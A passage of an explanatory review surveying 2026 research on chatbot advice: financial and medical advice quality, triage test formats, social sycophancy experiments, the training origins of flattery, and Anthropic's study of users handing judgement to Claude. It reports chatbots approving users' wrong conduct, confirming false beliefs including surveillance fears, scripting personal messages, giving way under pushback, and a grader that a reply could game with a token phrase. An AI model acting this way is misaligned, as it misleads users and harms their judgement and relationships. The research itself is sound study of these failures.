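The advice also depended on how people asked. Messages from people who knew less about finance contained less information about their situation, and simulated people who followed the replies had about 4% less wealth at 60, a gap of nearly $50,000. The gap was nearly $100,000 for messages from people who had never asked AI about money. Women's messages led to about 4% less wealth than men's, partly because the chatbot recommended fewer stocks. To find out why, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages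 that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from what men and women wrote, and one third from the stated gender alone. More detailed messages written by experts improved the advice on spending and saving, but the chatbot still let investments drift.

The simulated people followed the chatbot's advice exactly every year until they died, which no real person would do. The simulation also left out debt management, insurance and housing, where many households make their costliest mistakes. So although the study is good evidence about the quality of the advice, it can't show how much richer anyone would become by asking for it.

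### The question that came too late

Doctors have long asked questions before giving advice, but chatbots often give advice first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from July 2026 in which someone tells ChatGPT they are vomiting and suspect food poisoning. The reply recommends sips of water, bland food and rest, then lists warning signs, and only at the end asks about other medical conditions. A sick person might well stop reading after the food advice. If that person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

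Hua and colleagues tested three models available that month, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four such cases. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote about a sore leg that might be a pulled muscle. All three models suggested treatment for a strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot, although the patient had just been on a long journey and took hormonal contraception. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply.

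A short general instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the number of these replies from 9 to 0. It improved the content of the questions less, since only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. The models handled risks better when patients stated them openly. Even without the instruction, they corrected 8 of 9 unsafe plans, such as going to sleep and waiting for the symptoms to pass.

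Physicians wrote these cases to expose the problem, and each model was tested only once on each case, so 9 out of 12 is not an estimate of how often it happens. Giving some advice early can be sensible, but it becomes a problem when the advice confirms a harmless explanation that the patient has guessed and the chatbot has not checked.

### When a good answer leads to a bad decision

In a trial at Oxford, language models identified medical conditions far more often on their own than people did when using them. Bean and colleagues (2026), cited by Hua and colleagues, asked 1,298 members of the public to judge written medical scenarios. Models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command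 R+, all from 2024.

The models working alone were given the whole scenario, whereas participants had to decide which details to type in and which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. A person who types "bad headache" and leaves out the stiff neck will get advice that is reasonable for a headache alone. Participants were also only imagining the symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them in more detail or in less. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone would not close the gap, because the 2024 models already had enough. Better questions from the models might help more, but the July 2026 tests suggest that models still don't reliably ask them unprompted.

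Headline error rates for health advice also need to be read with care, because they depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which experts found 49.6% of answers problematic. The audit tested five chatbots from February 2025 with questions on subjects that attract false claims, such as stem cells and vaccines. The researchers warned that their deliberately adversarial questions may have overstated the problem (BMJ, 2026).

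In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's health product how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. It underestimated the urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, but that percentage is based on many variants of just four cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' answers fell within the accepted range 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the format.

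The format made a much bigger difference on the four emergencies. The six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers when they had to choose a letter from the original form, and in 50% when they answered in their own words. All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day instead of going to an emergency department at once. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that such advice can't be credited in a test with only one reply, though in a real conversation the patient could answer. But the advice also leaves a crucial step to the patient, and in the Oxford trial, people working with a chatbot's answers often reached the wrong conclusion.

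The best evidence on real decisions comes from a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings to advice about antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test probably would not.

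Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending stayed about the same. Doctors found the patients who were offered the chatbot clearer about their symptoms but less compliant. These patients were also less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The survey samples were small, however, and several of the survey estimates were imprecise.

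Patients who had access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This gives no sign of short-term harm, though they may have gone elsewhere or stayed at home. Doctors in China often prescribe more antibiotics than patients need, so some of the prescriptions these patients did not receive were probably unnecessary. The researchers do not estimate whether patients were better off overall, because they could not tell which of those prescriptions were needed or which of the extra tests found anything.

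## What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

There is no standard for checking a chatbot's advice about a quarrel comparable to a diagnosis for medical advice or an economic theory for saving advice. The chatbot also usually gets only one side of the story.

Suppose Ruth promises to drive her mother to a hospital appointment, then cancels on the day because she is tired. Her sister has to leave work to drive instead and is furious. Ruth describes this to a chatbot, adds that the hospital would have offered their mother another appointment within days, and asks whether she did anything wrong.

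The chatbot might agree with Ruth that hospitals rebook quickly and that missing the appointment would have done no harm. If the next free appointment was six weeks away, the chatbot has agreed with something false. It might instead correct her about the waiting time, then tell her that she was exhausted and did what was right for her. What it says about the hospital is now true, but it still approves of her conduct without considering her sister. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of the users themselves, including their actions, views and self-image. A reply that did not take Ruth's side might say that wanting a rest was reasonable but that cancelling so late left her sister with the problem, and suggest that Ruth apologise for the short notice.

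Sycophancy about facts is easier to test because researchers know the right answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the model is sure. Another test checks whether a model judges the same work differently when the user claims to have written it. Models still fail such tests. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established climate facts. Ruth's question has no known right answer, so researchers have to compare the chatbot's verdict with other people's.

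### How often do models approve of what users did?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of messages. A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly approved of the user's action, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. If A replies approved and D disapproved, the model's score, which the researchers call its action endorsement rate, was

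A / (A + D).

| Messages | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General questions asking for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | not compared | 47% |

The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure comes from the general questions, where models approved about 87% of the time and people 39%. The abstract gives the difference as 49% and the detailed results as 48%, but it is a gap in percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would have raised the models' rate only to 58%.

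The score leaves out the many replies that gave no explicit verdict. For the general questions, the median model's score is based on only 885 of its 3,027 replies. The 87% figure is therefore the share of explicit verdicts that favoured the user, not the share of all advice conversations in which chatbots approved of the user.

The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts whose writers had lost the vote, so the human rate of siding with the writer was bound to be zero. The 51% means the models sided with the writer in about half of the cases where the forum had not. Some of the models' verdicts may have been fair, since forum readers also hear only one side and may be harsher than most people. Most users probably bring less clear-cut cases.

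It is also unclear whose judgement a chatbot's reply should match. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions their method and interpretation. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too. The human answers to the general questions did come from unusual sources. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues says they were top-voted Reddit replies and the work of professional advice columnists, who risk little by being blunt with strangers.

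In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as neutral and objective. The results also held when they compared the models with paid online workers instead of Reddit voters. They leave open whether a user's friends would be closer to the chatbot or further from it.

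If Ruth rang a friend about the hospital appointment, the friend might well take her side too, but Ruth would probably discount the verdict a little because she would know the friend was fond of her. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it only repeated their own view.

### What a single conversation does

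To find out whether such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. (The 2025 preprint covers only two of them, with 1,604 people.) In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had approved. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to approve or disapprove, and the approving version approved about as often as leading commercial models.

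Afterwards, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received approval and people who received disapproval, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
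|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which matter most. The Decoder reported that one conversation made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, but that figure comes from the first experiment with imagined disputes. The reduction was about 10% for real conflicts. The widths of the confidence intervals imply effect sizes of very roughly 0.6 for conviction and 0.25 for willingness to repair. People already know a lot about a real quarrel, including how the other person looked at the time, so it makes sense that a chatbot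 would sway them less.

Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed either result, although people trusted replies labelled as AI less. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may partly explain why they made people less willing to make amends.

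Nobody checked what happened between the participants and the people they had quarrelled with, so we don't know whether those who said they were willing to apologise did so. The closest measure of behaviour was the letters participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters from people who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% from people who had received approval. But a letter written for researchers is easy to write, and apologising to the other person in real life might be harder.

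In the third experiment, which used real conflicts, there was also no vote on who had been at fault. Some participants had probably behaved well but faced a chatbot that disapproved of them anyway. If they became less sure of themselves and readier to apologise, that chatbot had misled them. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but not that its approval misleads them. The first two experiments are better evidence of that, as far as the forum's verdicts can be trusted.

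All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the difference may have arisen because approval made people more stubborn or because disapproval made them more contrite. A neutral reply would help separate these effects, but Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving replies. However, the two teams measured different things. A person can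 blame a sister no more than before and still decide that there is no need to apologise. And if people take neutrality as approval, that may explain why the two chatbots in the later study had similar effects.

Myra Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, but an experiment lasting one conversation can't test whether they do.

### Three weeks of agreement

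For their main project, Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies, with 3,075 people in total, on how a chatbot's agreement affects users' closest relationships. The first four covered what support people want from a chatbot, what they get, and what happens after weeks of use. The sycophantic chatbot was GPT-4o instructed to agree with users and support their views. The neutral one presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies.

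In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from a person than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt they had received more understanding and care (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but no more practical advice. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot, then imagined talking about it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

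The fourth study, which lasted three weeks, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Such topics bring out the differences between the chatbots, so the effects might be smaller in everyday use, where many questions give a chatbot little to agree or disagree with.

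Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and, separately, to close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it was still growing after three weeks. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over time, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

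Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Both groups were fairly satisfied, and few people would notice a difference of a fifth of a point. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be repeated. The groups spent similar amounts of time with others (d = −0.03), which fits the other month-long trials that found little displacement of time with others.

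Ibrahim and colleagues propose that the chatbot raises the standard by which people judge conversations with others. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for 41% of the lower satisfaction. The gap was smaller because the sycophantic group felt better understood by the chatbot, while feeling about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. But the researchers did not assign people to feel understood or not, so the percentage doesn't prove that this is how the effect arises. Something else about the sycophantic replies, such as their more self-focused advice, might have affected both how understood people felt and how satisfied they were.

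Comparisons with the no-chatbot group should show whether the sycophantic chatbot did harm or the neutral one helped. If talking to the neutral chatbot made people a little happier with their friends, perhaps by encouraging them to see the other side, the sycophantic group could be worse off than the neutral group but no worse off than people who used no chatbot. The main article doesn't settle this because it compares satisfaction and advice-seeking only between the two chatbot groups, leaving the no-chatbot comparisons to a supplement. The no-chatbot group also answered only the first and last surveys, so week-by-week comparisons with it aren't possible. The result is good evidence for building neutral chatbots rather than sycophantic ones, but weaker evidence about whether people should use a chatbot at all.

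Several possible harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot were no less humble about their own opinions and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people with a neutral or challenging chatbot. The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends or a high trust in AI. If they are real, they are small changes across many ordinary users, although three weeks may be too short to tell.

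### Why users' approval rewards the behaviour

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective.

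Cheng and colleagues found the same preference. Participants rated approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Users may thus give a conversation a better rating even when it leaves them more stubborn about a quarrel.

Suppose raters choose the approving reply 55 times in 100. Under the usual scoring formula, its score is then higher by

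ln(55 / 45) ≈ 0.20.

The lead is small, but training towards higher scores can magnify it. Unless something counteracts this, the chatbot may end up approving in far more than 55 cases out of 100.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because users complained that the chatbot raved about any idea they had, including plainly harmful ones. According to a Russian-language report for TechInsider (Gubailovsky, 2026), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes when it trained the update, so the model learned to please people instead of helping them. The flattery was crude enough for users to object, but an update that made the chatbot only slightly more agreeable might have raised its ratings without any complaints.

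However, most of the problem may arise before models are trained to win approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The developers had released a copy of each model after every stage of training, so the researchers could measure sycophancy before and after the models learned from preferences between replies. On a test of social sycophancy, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning only to predict text. After the next stage, in which they learned to imitate example answers, they scored 75% to 84%. The finished models scored 74% to 87%, so most of the increase happened before they were trained on preferences.

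Across three tests and three models, training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, sycophancy fell or stayed the same. Between the first stage and the last, the models also became less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, but their social sycophancy rose, which is another reason to treat the two problems separately.

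Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than the public's taste for flattery. That is persuasive for the models they studied, but these are small, with 3 to 8 billion adjustable parameters. Their developers also did not train them on the preferences of hundreds of millions of users, as in the GPT-4o case. Someone also had to write or select the example answers, and if they chose answers they expected users to like, approval still shaped the model at an earlier stage. In practice, this means a company can't fix flattery just by collecting better ratings.

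### How do the newest models score?

Sycophancy has not faded with newer models as many other faults have. Gubailovsky describes a study in which Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford took 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever cited papers that do not exist. Three quirks had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

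A model's sycophancy score depends on whether researchers test it through the website that the public uses or the programming interface (API) that developers use. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026), Klem and Peters reported sending the same messages both ways to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a review they cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through APIs. The public versions may include extra instructions, safety filters and other features, so the same model can answer differently on the website.

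The researchers used 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault. A language model checked whether each chatbot reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing of the events. The researchers also presented 1,000 disputes to the chatbot twice, once from each side, and asked only for a verdict. If it told both parties they were not at fault, it had contradicted itself by agreeing with whoever was speaking. This test therefore relies less on the forum being right.

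The public versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56. For a model that was sycophantic in half of its API replies, that would mean about 88% on the public site. DeepSeek was an exception, excusing both parties in 82.3% of disputes through the API but in only 43% on its website. Klem and Peters conclude that API tests may underestimate how much sycophancy ordinary users meet, though the DeepSeek result shows that such tests can also overestimate it.

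*SyPS* (2026) finds that models also respond to social cues in a message, such as signs that the user is confident, distressed or looking for validation. Test messages are often neutral, so they may not show how a model responds to someone who has just quarrelled with a sister. Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way over facts and the least sycophantic on a test of social sycophancy. A company that publishes one low score may therefore have fixed only one form of the problem.

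Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that Klem and Peters tested, but it added a caveat about "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging. Meng's letter raises a similar concern, that a less sycophantic chatbot may seem less empathetic and that people may use it less. Too much criticism can also harm users. A chatbot that listed every weakness in Ruth's job application could have kept her from applying, as the reassuring one did.

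## When do users hand their judgement to a chatbot?

By December, Ruth checks most decisions with the chatbot before making them. This may be no worse than asking a well-informed friend, or she may be losing touch with what she thinks and wants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) defined the difference in *Who's in Charge?* and then looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

Four researchers, two of them employed by Anthropic, call people disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Values here are lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might convince them, wrongly, that they are unsuited to other work, which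 would distort their beliefs. They might start to put pay and job titles first although they care more about creative work, which would distort their value judgements. Or Claude might draft a cover letter that stresses qualifications they are unsure of and leaves out why they want the job. If they send it unchanged, their action does not reflect their values.

Relying on someone else's judgement does not count as disempowerment by itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients often let a doctor choose the treatment. A patient loses nothing by trusting the doctor if they would have chosen the same treatment with medical training.

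Losing a skill does not by itself count as handing over judgement either. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go. The loss matters only if people need the skill to see their situation accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. Ruth could safely forget how to lay out a formal letter, but it would be more serious if she could no longer work out whether she had treated her sister fairly.

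Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values.

### How the researchers rated the conversations

The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.

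A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. For value judgements, a mild rating means the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but still decides for themselves, and a severe rating means they systematically leave moral questions to Claude. When Opus rated a conversation moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as the user regretting a message they had sent on Claude's advice.

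To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations in the sample. The model wrote a short description of what happened in each relevant conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and the model summarised each group, leaving out identifying details.

The researchers checked the judge against one person, who rated 50 separate conversations on seven scales. The judge gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "moderate" would do so for every answer except "none". In another check, the screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the judge would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

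### How common is it?

The judge flagged severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048%, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. The table combines these results with rates from Anthropic's summary.

| What may be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
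|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate cases may matter more than severe ones for everyday harm. Severe potential for distorted actions, where a user hands over many decisions in several parts of life, is very rare. Moderate potential, where a user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, is about 50 times as common.

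The rates also vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved like Claude.

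Sharma and colleagues worked out what their rates would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. By the same method, about 48,000 a day would show signs of actually distorted beliefs and 18,000 signs of distorted actions. The researchers call 100 million a conservative figure, given ChatGPT's size, but they also expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots. These are also numbers of conversations, and one troubled person can have several in a day.

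False alarms could account for much of the total, as with OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. The judge read 110,233 conversations, so wrongly rating just 1% of them as severe would have produced about 1,100 cases, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate of 1%. Some mistakes are visible in the results, which count some users who required Claude to call them "Master" as treating Claude as an authority. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates.

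The rating for beliefs depends mostly on what Claude wrote, such as whether it confirmed a false claim, while the ratings for value judgements and actions depend more on how much the user delegated. A user who asks Claude for a verdict on every quarrel could still receive a severe rating, even if the verdicts are fair and the user might have reached them alone.

The judge model also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user treating Claude as an authority, being attached to it, relying on it to function from day to day, and being vulnerable, for example because of a crisis or isolation. Distortion potential rose with the severity of each. But the same model rated everything from the same transcript, so a generally worrying conversation may have received high ratings on all the scales.

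The judge assessed each conversation separately, so it could not have connected Ruth's conversations over the year. It would probably have rated both her question about whether her sister's message sounded unfair and her doubts about the job six months later as mild at most. The method could also miss harm that users never mentioned. Someone who ends a friendship on Claude's advice and regrets it two years later is unlikely to go back to the same conversation and say so.

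Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial interest in finding little harm, though it published several unflattering results. The researchers released the judge's instructions so that others can apply them to different chatbots, but outsiders can't check the original ratings.

### What people hand over

Some of the severe cases go beyond everyday harm, or nearly do. In one group of conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were secretly watching them. But potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed with what the user already suspected, or was far too definite about something nobody could know, such as how a former partner would behave next week.

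Users seeking value judgements typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Potential distortion of beliefs usually grew over the course of a conversation, but potential distortion of value judgements mostly stayed level, as users asked one question after another about the same situation.

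When users relied on Claude to decide how to act, it most often gave them a complete script. In one group of conversations, some more than 100 exchanges long, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back to ask what to say next.

Users asked for nearly all of this and rarely objected. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude obliging instead of directing them back to their own views. That description fits the worrying cases, but not everyone who asks for advice. In its later study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that people disputed Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, and that 22% of people seeking any kind of guidance mentioned also looking for support elsewhere. But disputing an answer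 does not always lead to a more independent view. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where people pushed back, so some may have argued until it agreed.

### Is it harmful to send a message that a chatbot wrote?

Suppose Ruth wants to apologise to her sister about a hospital appointment, cannot find the words and sends a text that a chatbot wrote. If the message expresses what she means, she has acted on her values, perhaps more successfully than she could have alone. People have long bought printed cards and asked friends to check difficult letters. Someone writing in a second language may sound more like themselves with help.

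On the other hand, people often work out what they think while they write. If Ruth had struggled with the apology herself, she might have realised that she was sorry about the short notice but still angry about something else. A script can hide that from both sisters. Her sister may also take the careful wording as a sign of effort Ruth did not make.

Sharma and colleagues found a group of about 50 conversations in which users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially after a rejection, and users whose messages were well received had less reason to return to the conversation. By their own account, some users were harmed by sending these messages, but we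 can't tell from their comments how often this happens.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) found both benefits and drawbacks to AI help with writing about gratitude. In the experiment, 401 people wrote either a letter thanking someone or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. An AI helper called Ami either suggested the next words, which people could accept with one key, or asked questions and left the writing to them. The researchers randomly assigned each person a task and a type of help.

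Most measures of wellbeing improved in all four groups, and positive feelings rose more among people who were offered words. People who were asked questions felt more strongly that the text was a human's work. Among those offered words, people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of the text and less control over it. This last result is only a correlation, and people with little to say may have both accepted more suggestions and cared less about the text. Nobody wrote without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the help itself made people feel better.

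A script that the user wants and agrees with is not clearly harmful, even if it counts as potential disempowerment. There is more reason to worry about someone who has sent fifty scripted messages in a row, because neither they nor the recipient may know what the sender would have said without a script.

### High ratings and a rising trend

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. This matches the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies, although nobody knows how those users would have rated more cautious answers.

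Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. This is partly built into the measure, because regret was one of the signs the judge looked for. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was spread over several months, and a change of model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal subjects also became more common, but the rates rose within those subjects too, so the change of subject can't explain the whole increase. Users may have grown more willing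 to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which scores replies during training, would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the best reply from larger and larger sets of them. If it tended to score disempowering replies lower, their share among its choices should have fallen as the sets grew. The share hardly changed, even though Anthropic had trained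 this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

On this evidence, training on such scores would neither fix the problem nor make it much worse. The result depends on how another model classified replies as disempowering, and those classifications were noisy. In some cases, two replies gave identical advice, and the grader accepted one only because it added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to score well with that grader might learn to add the phrase and keep making decisions for people.

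### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

Handing a single decision to a chatbot doesn't weaken a person's abilities, but doing so regularly might. Experiments on this mostly use tasks that have a correct answer.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. When the researchers had the assistant give wrong advice, people scored lower than those without an assistant, yet consulting it made them more confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts cognitive surrender with using a calculator, which does the arithmetic but leaves the reasoning to the person.

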